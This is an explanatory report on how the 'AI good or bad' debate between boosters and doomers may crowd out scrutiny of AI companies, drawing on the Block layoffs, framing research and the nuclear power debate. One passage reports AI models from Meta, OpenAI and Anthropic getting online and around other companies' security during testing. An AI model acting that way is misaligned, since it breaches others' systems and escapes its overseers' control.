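# The "AI good or AI bad" debate and what it leaves unasked about AI companies

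## The good-or-bad question and the company question

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) often comes down to whether the technology is good or bad. Journalists sort the people who speak about it into boosters, who expect great benefits and want companies to build fast, and doomers, who warn that AI could end in catastrophe. For some years critics have complained that this debate leaves out how the companies that build AI behave, how they treat workers, and how much market and political power they hold. That complaint combines claims about what journalists publish, why they publish it, and what readers take from it, and someone could accept some of these claims and reject the rest.

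On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that he would cut about 4,000 jobs and leave just under 6,000. *Fortune* published two stories about the layoff within a day of each other. The headline of Estrada's *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* (2026) presents AI as the cause of the job loss, while that of Angelo's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (2026) presents the layoff as Dorsey's act and, in the rest of the line, gives AI as his reason.

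Readers who see only Estrada's headline will probably wonder which jobs AI will take next and whether even the people who build it are safe, while those who see only Angelo's are more likely to wonder whether Dorsey had to make the cuts, what else he could have cut, and who gained.

The articles are less clear-cut than their headlines. Estrada followed Debbie O'Brien, an engineer who had joined Block weeks earlier, and described in detail how the company handled its staff. A manager broke off a training session and told everyone to check their email. After hours of not knowing, O'Brien found the termination papers at about half past midnight. Angelo reported Dorsey's admission that the cuts were partly a reaction to overhiring during the pandemic, but spent more of the article on whether other employers would follow. Readers therefore learn more about how Block treated a worker from the story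 with AI in its headline than from the one with the boss in its headline, so counting headlines can be a misleading way to judge coverage.

### Frames, agendas and crowding out

Communication researchers call the difference between the two headlines a difference of framing. Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives a definition that researchers still often cite, in which to frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to promote a particular reading. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though it need not do all four. Entman's example is American reporting during the cold war, which presented a foreign civil war as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their atheistic aggression and offered American support for the other side as the remedy.

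The Block headlines differ mainly in the cause they give, and changing the cause tends to change the remedy. If O'Brien lost the job because of AI, the sensible response is to prepare for AI, and O'Brien's own advice to others in tech was to put their finances in order and reduce fixed costs such as housing. If O'Brien lost the job because of Dorsey, the remedies might include notice periods, severance terms and pressure from shareholders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating software as human, gives the starker example of a self-driving car that crashes. People may talk about the car's poor judgement when the responsibility lies with its developers, the company or the operators, though according to the review, researchers still need controlled studies to establish how much such language matters.

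A valence frame presents a subject mainly as good or bad, in terms of benefits or costs. In the standard demonstration, an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Entman retells, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The safe programme was chosen by 72 per cent when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22 per cent when it was described as letting 400 die. De Vreese and Lecheler suggest in their encyclopedia entry, *Framing Theory*, that valenced frames can shift support for an issue, while neutral ones may shift only how people interpret it.

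They also list frames that appear across many topics, including the attribution of responsibility, which covers who caused a problem and who should fix it. The critics of AI coverage want more use of a similar frame, public accountability, in which the writer asks who controls a technology, in whose interest, and who answers for harm. A writer can combine this frame with a valence frame. For example, "Block's managers behaved badly" assigns responsibility and is as negative as "AI destroys jobs".

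Agenda-setting is the news media's influence on which issues people think are important, with more coverage making an issue seem more important. Crowding out happens when attention to one question reduces attention to another. This can happen because a front page has limited room, but a story about one question can also lead reporters to related questions.

### Boosters, doomers and the cautious middle

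In September 2026, the news agency AFP wrote a guide to the camps in the AI debate, which the South African broadcaster eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The guide describes two opposing sides and a cautious group between them.

AFP's doomers include Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The boosters, whom AFP called accelerationists, include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's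 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is also in this group because he thinks their warnings are overblown. The middle group is made up of companies: OpenAI under Sam Altman, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

The labels leave out a lot. Amodei both warns about AI and sells it, and AFP reported that this has drawn accusations of hypocrisy. LeCun, Tan and Huang are in the same camp for different reasons. LeCun disagrees with Hinton about how likely a catastrophe is, Tan objects that small companies cannot absorb the cost of safety rules, and Huang has a financial interest in selling chips. "Doomer" usually means someone who warns of human extinction or something comparable, and it is often an insult, but Angelo used it in the Block story for people who expect AI to destroy white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, had just made a prediction of that kind, although AFP places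 Microsoft in the cautious middle.

Sorting people into two sides also leaves no obvious place for those who worry mainly about harm happening now. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites earlier research that found four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks, and a balanced view of risks. AFP's guide covers three of these reasonably well, but it names nobody whose main subject is immediate harm or corporate power.

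That is a little odd given AFP's account of how OpenAI began. Its first backers, including Elon Musk, set it up partly because they did not trust a particular company, Google, with the technology.

### Telling the two kinds of question apart

The wording of a question does not always show whether it is about AI or about a firm. One test is whether the answer would change if another firm, or the same firm acting differently, supplied the same AI system. If it would, the question is company-level, meaning it is about the conduct or power of particular firms. Otherwise it is technology-level, meaning it is about what AI does or will do, whoever builds it.

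The test fails if it only compares different firms and leaves out how the same firm could have acted differently. If every developer skipped the same safety check, swapping one developer for another would change nothing. The resulting harm would look like a property of the technology, even though any of them could have run the check.

Extinction risk comes closest to being a question about the technology alone. If Yudkowsky is right, it hardly matters who builds the AI. Some milder evidence points the same way. In August 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all, within a few weeks, described models that got online and around other companies' security. Since three rivals had much the same trouble, any builder probably faces the risk. But Meta attributed its own case to a "misconfiguration" during testing by a contractor,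 which accidentally gave the model internet access. A more careful set-up would have prevented that. The case therefore raises a question about Meta and its contractor, namely who checks the test environment, as well as the question of how dangerous the technology can become.

When a chatbot gives a distressed child dangerous advice, some questions are about the technology, such as how often systems of this kind produce such replies and whether anyone can reliably stop them. Others are about the company, such as whether it checked ages, whether it tuned the product to hold a child's attention, and what its staff did after the first complaint. The media scholar Joseph Jones described an older case of this sort in Scientific American's *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*. By Jones's account, Facebook had revenue goals to meet, so it used AI to keep people on the platform longer, and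 it designed addictive features while knowing that they harmed teenage girls. If that is right, a company with similar software and a different goal would have done less damage.

To judge how much a layoff reflects on AI and how much on the employer, we can ask whether another employer with the same AI would have made the same cuts. The employer may or may not have built the AI. Block, which cut 4,000 people, had built a tool of its own called Goose. Dorsey's letter to shareholders implied that other employers would have done the same, predicting that most companies would reach his conclusion within a year. This presents his own decision as a consequence of AI. The economist Anton Korinek lent the prediction some support when he told Angelo that once a few companies start, competition may push others to follow. However, Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI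 Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Angelo also cited an Oxford Economics report which found that many layoffs that chief executives blamed on AI came from earlier overhiring. The layoffs therefore raise questions about both AI and the company, and nobody can tell from the announcement alone how much each contributed.

A data centre is a mixed case of a different kind. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that data centres' electricity demand rose 17 per cent in 2025, against 3 per cent for electricity demand overall. The same machines would need the same power under a new owner. But the company decides where to build, whether to pay for the new grid connection and what to tell the neighbours beforehand, within whatever the local authority allows. Daly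 is concerned with whether residents get a say at all. The test cannot settle that question, because the answer depends partly on governments.

Imagining another company in OpenAI's place also needs care when the concern is market power. If the replacement is just as large, the concern remains. The answer changes only if the replacement is smaller or if many companies take OpenAI's place. Concentration therefore counts as a company-level question only when the imagined replacement can differ in size as well as conduct.

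### Naming a company is not scrutinising it

Nearly every AI story names a company, because companies make the products and the announcements, but the name can mean very little. In Ortutay's headline, for example, Meta makes the disclosure and the model does the hacking.

Coverage of a company's business performance is also distinct from coverage of its conduct. Angelo told readers that Block's shares had risen nearly 18 per cent on the Friday and that its quarterly gross profit was $2.87 billion, up 24 per cent from a year earlier. Investors need these figures, but the figures bear on Block's conduct only if someone uses them to ask why it was dismissing two-fifths of its staff while its profit was growing.

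Scrutiny of conduct means checking what a firm did against what it said, what it knew or what it owed people. Constantz and Mason (2026) did this with the same layoff in the Bloomberg article *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing*, where they examined whether AI was driving the cuts or was a pretext for ordinary cost-cutting after the company had expanded too far. A program that searched articles for the word "Block" would count both their piece and a report on the share price, so a study that finds company names throughout AI news has not shown that the coverage scrutinizes what those companies do.

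### The thesis, in four claims

The best-known statement of the complaint comes from the AI Now Institute, an American research group that campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, objects to a "misplaced focus" on whether individual AI systems or applications are good or bad, and to time spent on moral puzzles about hypothetical worlds. It argues that people should ask whether "OpenAI's unaccountable power", together with Microsoft's monopoly and the business model of the tech economy, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. AI Now's reasoning is that a few firms hold most of the computing resources, talent and routes to revenue, so they benefit when the field treats bigger models as better, and judging any single chatbot does not address their control.

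The question AI Now proposes instead is still a good-or-bad question, but about a company's power rather than a product. The thesis is therefore about what people judge, and it gives no reason to stop judging. The question about products still matters too. AI Now says its case holds whether or not the technology works well, but a parent or a hospital still has to know whether it does, and OpenAI's power would trouble fewer people if nobody had a use for ChatGPT.

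Others have reached similar conclusions. Jones wrote in Scientific American that people should worry about who owns AI rather than fear the technology itself. In December 2026 Daly complained that the conversation had become too focused on whether to embrace or restrict AI. Daly runs a project that builds decentralised digital infrastructure, and Daly's article proposes decentralisation as one remedy.

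Entman's account of the months before the 1991 Gulf War may be the best model for the complaint. American politicians and journalists argued hard over whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first. Hardly anyone with influence proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so it got little coverage, gained few supporters and put no pressure on politicians. Critics such as AI Now think the debate between boosters and doomers leaves out the companies in a similar way. The comparison clarifies their thesis but doesn't show that it is true. Testing the thesis requires dividing it into claims that evidence could contradict.

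1. **Journalists organise AI coverage by valence.** A tally of gloomy and cheerful sentences will not establish this. Entman warned that coders often add up positive and negative statements and ignore which ones stand out, and an article full of gloomy sentences may still have a broken corporate promise at its centre. Content analyses, which code texts systematically, vary in how well they deal with the problem; one of the newest, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), labels 12,924 news articles for the moral of the story as well as for valence.
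2. **Company conduct gets little space.** Little compared with what? The share could be small next to product news and still larger than the share that car makers or banks get. Whoever does the counting has to keep conduct apart from names and share prices.
3. **The valence framing causes the neglect.** This is the hardest to show, because the neglect could have other causes. Investigating a company takes documents and willing insiders, and reporters might lack both even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. De Vreese and Lecheler note that researchers have little systematic knowledge of how frames come about in the first place, though journalists seem most likely to adopt the framing of elites when an issue is fairly new. The answer matters in practice. If coverage of conduct is thin for its own reasons, an editor can assign more reporters to the companies and leave the boosters and doomers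 to their argument.
4. **Audiences follow.** People who read good-or-bad coverage would have to end up less concerned about the companies than they would otherwise be. Entman was careful to say that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences anyone. Some studies that de Vreese and Lecheler review found framing effects lasting several weeks, and others saw them fade quickly. The best-known version of this claim for AI is the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, and researchers have tested it in experiments.

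## Theories of how one debate can displace another

Scholars of media and technology have suggested several ways the quarrel between boosters and doomers could lead journalists to neglect the conduct of AI companies. The quarrel may take up space that could otherwise go to covering the companies. Its participants may define the problem in a way that leaves the companies out, or describe machines as acting without mentioning anyone who makes decisions. Both sides may also argue from shared assumptions that a critic of the companies would dispute. Under a rival theory, alarm about AI brings more attention to everything connected with it, including the companies.

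### Limited space

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, is the classic account of how problems compete for attention. They compete in what the paper calls public arenas, such as news organisations, courts, legislatures and religious groups. Each arena has a carrying capacity, meaning the number of problems it can deal with at once. Airtime, column space, staff, money and the energy or compassion that people can spare all limit this capacity.

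In *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States*, Shaimaa and Bialous (2023) apply the model to an issue that has struggled to get noticed. They stress that a problem's success in getting attention has little to do with how many people it harms. Drama, novelty and a fit with what the culture already cares about help a problem, and saturation hurts it. Human extinction is more dramatic than a dispute over a subcontractor's pay.

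Shaimaa and Bialous also explain that the competition happens at two levels. AI competes with inflation and war for a place in the news, and within the subject of AI, rival accounts of what the problem is compete with each other. The complaint about boosters and doomers is about competition within the subject, while most of the research is about competition between subjects.

*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992), the best-known test of whether one issue displaces another, argued that the public agenda is a zero-sum game, in which one issue rises only if another falls. An American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements and fitted in 12 to 15 stories. The audience's attention was limited too. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, people named at most four or five on average.

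Zhu put the idea into an equation for the change in the share of people who call an issue the country's most important problem. With one rival issue it comes to this:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of people already concerned about the issue, and Q is the share concerned about its rival. M and N are the amounts of news about the issue and the rival. All four are measured in the previous period, and the researcher estimates the weights b and c from data. The term with M and Q represents recruitment, in which news about the issue shifts people's concern from the rival to the issue. The term with N and P represents defection, in which news about the rival shifts concern the other way.

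Zhu tried the model on 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991, using 16 national polls, the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news on three networks. The issues were the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. As the theory predicts, war news drew people away from the deficit, and deficit news drew them away from the war. But both kinds of news increased concern about the recession, which Zhu explained by noting that reporters covering the war and the deficit often speculated about the damage to the economy. Recession news seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but the effect was not statistically significant. Zhu still counted this as competition and called competition the norm. If the results that were not significant are left out, two of the six relationships support the theory and two go against it.

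For AI, the recession result matters more than the main finding. Concern spread because stories about one subject kept mentioning its effect on another. Extinction risk and OpenAI's conduct are much more closely related than a war and a recession, so one would expect concern to spread between them at least as much.

Whether one debate displaces another depends heavily on the size of the news budget. Suppose a newspaper's AI desk runs 20 stories a month, of which 10 are about whether AI is good or bad, 4 about how companies behave and 6 about products. A group of famous scientists then warns of extinction, and the editor wants 5 more stories on that. If the desk can still run only 20 stories, it has to drop 5 others. If the editor cuts the other two topics in proportion, company conduct loses 2 stories and products lose 3.

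| A month on the AI desk | Good or bad | Company conduct | Products | Total | Conduct's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 20% |
| After it, same budget | 15 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 10% |
| After it, double the budget | 24 | 6 | 10 | 40 | 15% |

The editor could also have cut all five stories from product coverage and left coverage of company conduct alone. A fixed budget means some stories must be cut, but not necessarily the ones critics want covered.

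Now suppose that the editor responds to the warning by doubling the desk's output. Conduct falls to 15 per cent of the coverage, so a researcher who measured shares would report crowding out, but readers get 6 stories about conduct instead of 4. Whether the warning helped depends on what the editor would have done without it. If the desk would have stayed at 20 stories, the warning added 2 about conduct. If the desk would have doubled its output anyway and kept its old mix, readers would have had 8, so the warning left them with 2 fewer. Hardly anyone can observe what would have happened without the warning, which is one reason arguments about distraction go on for so long.

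More coverage does not give readers more time, though. Zhu thought the growth of cable news and specialist magazines had added a great deal of material without increasing the number of issues the audience could hold in mind.

There is some evidence of displacement within a single subject. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, attention to the government and attention to the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu, moved in opposite directions for months, both on Twitter and in news coverage, regardless of the outlet's politics. One target of blame displaced another, which resembles what critics fear for AI, but in this case a company's owner was one of the targets and got plenty of attention.

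If limited space explains the neglect, there should be fewer stories about AI companies' conduct in the weeks when the debate over whether AI is good or bad gets the most coverage. The drop should be largest where space is fixed, as on a front page. If the number of stories holds steady or rises, the theory fails for AI.

### How a frame defines the problem

Even a newspaper with unlimited pages could leave the companies out if its reporters understood the problem in a way that gave companies no role. *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, sorts Americans' arguments about nuclear power into "packages", each built around a central idea with its own images and slogans. In the progress package, nuclear power is the next step in a history of useful inventions, and its opponents are afraid of change. In the runaway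 package, people have released something they cannot control. In the public accountability package, the trouble is that profit-seeking companies run the plants and hide what goes on there. One of its slogans was the question of whether we would have solar power if Exxon owned the sun.

Accountability is a separate issue from progress and catastrophe. A company can run a safe reactor while overcharging customers and lying to the regulator, and an honest, closely supervised company can run a dangerous type of reactor. So two people can argue for years about whether nuclear power means progress or catastrophe without asking whether reactor owners behave well, and settling the first question would not answer the second. In the AI debate, boosters mostly use the progress frame and doomers mostly use the runaway frame.

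*Communicating Climate Change* (Nisbet, 2009) builds on Gamson and Modigliani's work and lists more frames that recur in disputes about science. Besides progress, runaway technology and accountability, it includes economic development, morality, scientific uncertainty, a middle way between extremes, and conflict and strategy. Writers who use the conflict frame concentrate on who is winning, personalities and tactics. A newspaper guide to boosters and doomers partly uses this frame.

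Nisbet also warns against confusing a frame with a position, because any frame can include supporting, opposing or neutral arguments. American conservatives used the economic frame to oppose action on climate change, and environmentalists then used it to promise green jobs. Similarly, a company's defender can use the accountability frame to argue that the firm submits to more outside testing than its rivals. Coverage that used this frame more often would not necessarily be more hostile.

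The history of nuclear power gives the theory some support. Nisbet describes two decades in which officials and journalists presented nuclear power almost entirely as progress, with slogans such as "atoms for peace". Gamson and Modigliani point out that the press made little of a partial meltdown at a reactor near Detroit in 1966. People did not yet have a common way of talking about nuclear power that made the accident seem important.

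Later events fit less well. In the mid-1970s consumer advocates began to call the nuclear industry a powerful special interest. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania followed in March 1979. Earlier that month cinemas had begun showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor crisis and the industry's secrecy and incompetence. In Nisbet's account, accountability and runaway technology became the two main ways of understanding the accident, and journalists looked for construction flaws and bad management at plants across the country. Fear of the technology and suspicion of the companies grew together. It probably helped that consumer advocates had been making their case for several years, so reporters who needed someone to explain the accident knew whom to call.

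Nisbet warns people who want more of the accountability frame that it may not win new supporters. When Democrats and scientists in the climate debate accused the Bush administration of waging a "war on science", the charge energized people who already agreed, while others probably ignored it as bickering among elites or, if they were Republicans, took offence.

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars who work on AI and its future. The scholars felt that stories about AI were split between presenting it as a threat and as a miracle cure, and all of them found this unhelpful. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies. Chubb and colleagues note that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories, not the stories themselves.

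When the interviewers asked what was missing, the answers covered nine themes, including health, the environment, social justice and spirituality, with topics ranging from gardening and bird migration to racism and universal basic income. None of the themes was company conduct, although the scholars did worry about companies as storytellers. The polarised debate may well leave a lot out, but company conduct would have to compete with all these other topics for attention in a better debate.

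A researcher can test the theory article by article. If the way writers define the problem keeps companies out of the discussion, articles with a progress or runaway frame should contain an accountability frame less often than other AI articles. If the frames often appear together, as they did after Three Mile Island, the theory is wrong about AI, at least for the period studied.

### Sentences without people

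Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, thought that the trouble began with the word "technology". *Technology: The Emergence of a Hazardous Concept* (1997) argues that the word's modern sense is recent. People in the early nineteenth century spoke of machines or of "the mechanic arts". Systems such as the railway then developed, combining locomotives and track with a company, its investors, a trained workforce and a body of law. English speakers needed a name for something so large and mixed, and they came to use "technology".

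A speaker can use one abstract noun for a whole arrangement of equipment, firms, workers and rules, then make that noun the subject of an active verb, as in "technology is changing the way we work". This makes a string of decisions by identifiable people sound like the behaviour of a single object. Listeners can welcome or dread the change, but they don't think to ask who chose it. Saying "banks will let software reject applicants" instead of "AI will transform hiring" tells listeners who is making the decision and whom they could complain to.

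Political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which Butterick summarises and applies to AI in *Extinction-level capitalism*, describes a mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California, Davis. The harvester worked very well, but only growers with plenty of capital could afford one. It reduced the number of tomato growers in California from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 and eliminated some 32,000 jobs, though it was neither faulty nor misused.

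Marx wants readers to look behind the machine to the people, and Winner wants them to look at the machine as well, because its price and design can determine who stays in business. Winner thought the real choices came early, when people decided whether to pursue the technology at all and how to design it. Most of that freedom is gone once people have spent money and formed habits. The answer to the previous section's question, whether another builder would have caused the same harm, therefore depends on what that builder made. Another laboratory selling the same machine at the same price would have ruined the same growers, but a laboratory that set out to build a small, cheap harvester might not have.

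Winner also noticed that people who objected to the way the harvester was changing farming were labelled "antitechnology" or "antiprogress". A debate about whether technology was good or bad had displaced an argument about who gains and who loses, long before today's arguments about chatbots.

The link between grammar and neglect looks weaker in the critics' own prose. In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal complain that people hide political choices by treating AI as a neutral technology. They also write that AI "demands a massive concentration of capital, data, computing, and control". AI is the subject of that sentence, but they go on to name Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta and criticise their dominance.

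Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing several AI companies on behalf of clients, argues that AI will corrode democracy even if it works as intended, because it will concentrate wealth. The essay also criticizes what Butterick calls the Skynet fallacy, the habit of imagining AI risk through films such as *The Terminator* when the likelier dangers are slow and boring. The essay is about corporate power, but it mostly refers to the executives it quotes as "a certain AI CEO" or "another AI CEO", so counting company names would mislead here too, by missing the criticism.

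Grammar could still matter to someone who reads only a headline. If the theory is right, people who read "AI rejected the applicant" will hold the bank less responsible than people who read "the bank rejected the applicant using AI". If readers blame the bank equally either way, they are filling in the people that the first wording leaves out. Experimenters have tested this kind of wording directly, and their results appear later in this report.

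### Premises that both sides share

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes a company pulled between "doomers" and "boomers", Hao's word for boosters. Hao sees the two camps as less opposed than they look, because both believe that artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most tasks, is coming and will change everything, and that it matters enormously who builds it. They differ on whether to hurry. Much of the book is about people who appear in neither camp's story, such as data workers in Kenya and Chileans who fought a data centre. Hao compares the AI companies to empires that take land, labour and resources in the name of progress.

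In the essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. The critic accepts a company's boast that its product is enormously powerful, but predicts terrible results instead of good ones. If a social media company tells advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, a criti-hyper says that the company controls our minds. A better critic would check whether the advertising works.

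This differs from the problem-definition theory, because two people can share the same premises while using opposite frames. If Hao and Vinsel are right, a newspaper that balances every booster with a doomer still presents only one side on the points where the two agree. It would also need to quote someone who doubts the company's account of its own product, or who doubts that the product is inevitable.

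Doubt about the technology's power has weakened since Vinsel wrote, before ChatGPT. AI systems can now do a great deal that sounded like salesmanship in 2021, so the shared belief in their power is now mostly true. A critic's argument is weak if it depends on the products being weak. The belief that AI's arrival is inevitable is more open to challenge. De Kleijn and Fourmont-Fingal, drawing on lectures by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that people who believe nobody can stop AI find it hard even to ask whether anyone wants it, and that politics then becomes a performance.

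But many doomers think AI development can be stopped. Tegmark's open letter asked laboratories to pause, which would make little sense if they had no choice. Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid the work. Someone who says OpenAI should stop because AI could cause extinction is making a demand about a company's conduct. Hao's description may well fit people inside OpenAI who think AI is dangerous and want their own firm to build it first, but it does not fit people who want nobody to build it. News reports call both groups doomers.

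Researchers can test this theory by looking in both camps' publications for disagreement over whether advanced AI is inevitable. If nearly all boosters and doomers treat it as certain to come and argue only about how to respond, the evidence supports the theory. If a large share of the warnings call on named companies to stop, or on governments to stop them, the two camps do not share that premise.

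### Concerns that reinforce each other

All these theories treat the debate about AI's dangers as a rival of the debate about AI companies. The opposite theory, complementarity, holds that each debate brings attention to the other. *A topic among others*, a study based on interviews with Finnish journalists about the pandemic, describes a "spiral of attention". A striking event leads newsrooms to put more people on a subject, and those people need follow-up stories and fresh angles. Competing outlets join in, which makes the subject seem even more newsworthy. If an editor assigns a reporter to AI because of extinction warnings, the reporter will still need stories in the third month, and the companies are an obvious subject. The spiral slows when journalists run out of angles and readers get tired, so stories about the companies' conduct may get much less attention if they come late.

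Hilgartner and Bosk's model covers how problems grow as well as how they crowd each other out. They thought that arenas feed one another, so that a court case produces news and the news produces a hearing, and that this feedback makes problems grow until competition and lack of drama check them. People who cite the model only for the scarcity of attention leave out its account of growth.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of whether a new issue displaces old ones. In *The rise and fall of global health issues*, Smith, Shiffman and colleagues (2021) compared attention to HIV/AIDS, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease in 2019 and 2020 across aid, the drug industry, research, news and civil society. If a limited agenda must drop old problems to admit a new one, attention to all three diseases should have fallen in every arena. Some indicators fell, by up to 21 per cent, but others rose, by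 up to 41 per cent. The news media was among the arenas with increases. Smith and colleagues concluded that the agenda had expanded in places. They could not say how much faster attention to the three diseases might have grown without the pandemic, and they thought COVID-19 might have displaced issues they did not measure.

Money seems to be more limited than attention. Smith and colleagues also note that aid for HIV/AIDS displaced aid for malaria and for health care generally in the mid-2000s. A charity or a legislature with a fixed budget for AI has to choose between research on catastrophic risk and help for displaced workers, even if voters care about both.

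Psychologists call their version of this limit the "finite pool of worry", the idea that when one worry grows, others shrink. Elke Weber popularised the phrase in a 2006 paper on why global warming did not frighten people, building on work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. Her evidence included farmers in Argentina who worried less about politics as they came to worry more about the climate, although the political risks had not changed. Hilgartner and Bosk had suggested something similar, that people attend first to problems that affect them directly and have only a little "surplus compassion" for the rest. Someone afraid of being laid off because of AI may have little concern to spare for people who label data abroad. In that case, worry about their own job, rather than talk of extinction, displaces the other concern.

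The way researchers word a question strongly affects whether worry looks finite. Nisbet cites a poll from December 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, in which Americans named the top priority for the new president. Only 1 per cent said climate change or the environment, and more than 40 per cent said the economy. A month later the Pew Research Center had people rate 20 problems one by one, and 30 per cent called global warming a top priority. It still came last, but in the first poll people could give only one answer, so anyone who chose the economy could not also choose climate change.

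Evidence from the pandemic also counted against the finite pool of worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed people in Britain in 2019 and again in June 2020 and found that concern about climate change had not declined. Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately. People who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about climate change as well, while public attention to climate change dropped as attention to the virus rose. Weber, the researcher most closely associated with the finite pool, was thus among those who found that the limit applies better to attention than to worry.

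If people in an experiment read a story about extinction and still worry about bias or job losses, the experiment has shown that worry is not finite, at least for the length of the experiment. Space on a front page may still be finite, so the experiment cannot rule out that newsrooms' stories about extinction displace coverage of other harms from AI. A study of front pages could test that, but it could not show what readers feel.

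President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a possible example of complementarity. It followed months of warnings about catastrophe and required developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests, but it also had sections on workers, discrimination and competition. The warnings clearly did not keep those subjects out of the order. They may not have helped to get them included, though, since campaigners against discriminatory software had been pressing officials for years.

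| Theory | Prediction for AI | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited space | Stories about company conduct become scarcer when the good-or-bad argument surges, most of all where space is fixed | Weekly counts, not only shares, on front pages and in whole outlets, before and after major warnings |
| Problem definition | Articles with a progress or runaway frame seldom contain accountability | Coding of which frames appear together in the same article |
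| Sentences without people | Readers blame companies less when AI is the subject of the sentence | Experiments that change only the wording |
| Shared premises | Boosters and doomers alike treat the arrival of advanced AI as settled | Analysis of what each camp publishes, including demands that firms stop |
| Complementarity | Alarm about AI leads to more stories, hearings and money concerning the companies | Records of coverage, legislation and funding over time, with an estimate of what would have happened anyway |

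## The dispute over whether warnings serve the companies that issue them

Newsrooms could neglect AI companies without anyone planning it, but many critics suspect a plan. They think executives benefit from warning that AI could end humanity, partly because the warnings draw scrutiny away from the executives' own conduct. Defenders reply that the executives mean what they say. Both could be right, since people often benefit from things they sincerely believe, but much of the argument since 2023 has treated the two claims as incompatible.

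### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark runs, published its letter calling for a pause in training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell examined the costs of ever larger language models. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's team on the ethics of AI, and both lost their jobs in the dispute over the paper, although Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

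The four were unhappy with the citation and published a reply within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but thought its fears about future machine minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted the debate framed around public accountability, with laws requiring companies to disclose what goes into their systems and answer for the results.

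The letter's signatories did address the companies, though. They described laboratories caught in an out-of-control race, wrote that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions, and asked for legal liability when AI causes harm.

Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This gave the critics a better target, because some of the people issuing the warning were now also selling AI. In June the editors of *Nature* argued that doomsday talk suited the technology companies and delayed regulation of the harm AI was already doing. In August Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who worked at a research institute that Gebru founded, made a similar case in *Scientific American*, pointing to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

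*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives an example of what the critics feared. In a 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed for themselves. A few months after that, according to AlgorithmWatch, she pushed to water down much of the European Union's AI Act. The group says the executives may have agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, but thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and went along with it. It adds that politicians and journalists probably found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

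### The accusation in 2026

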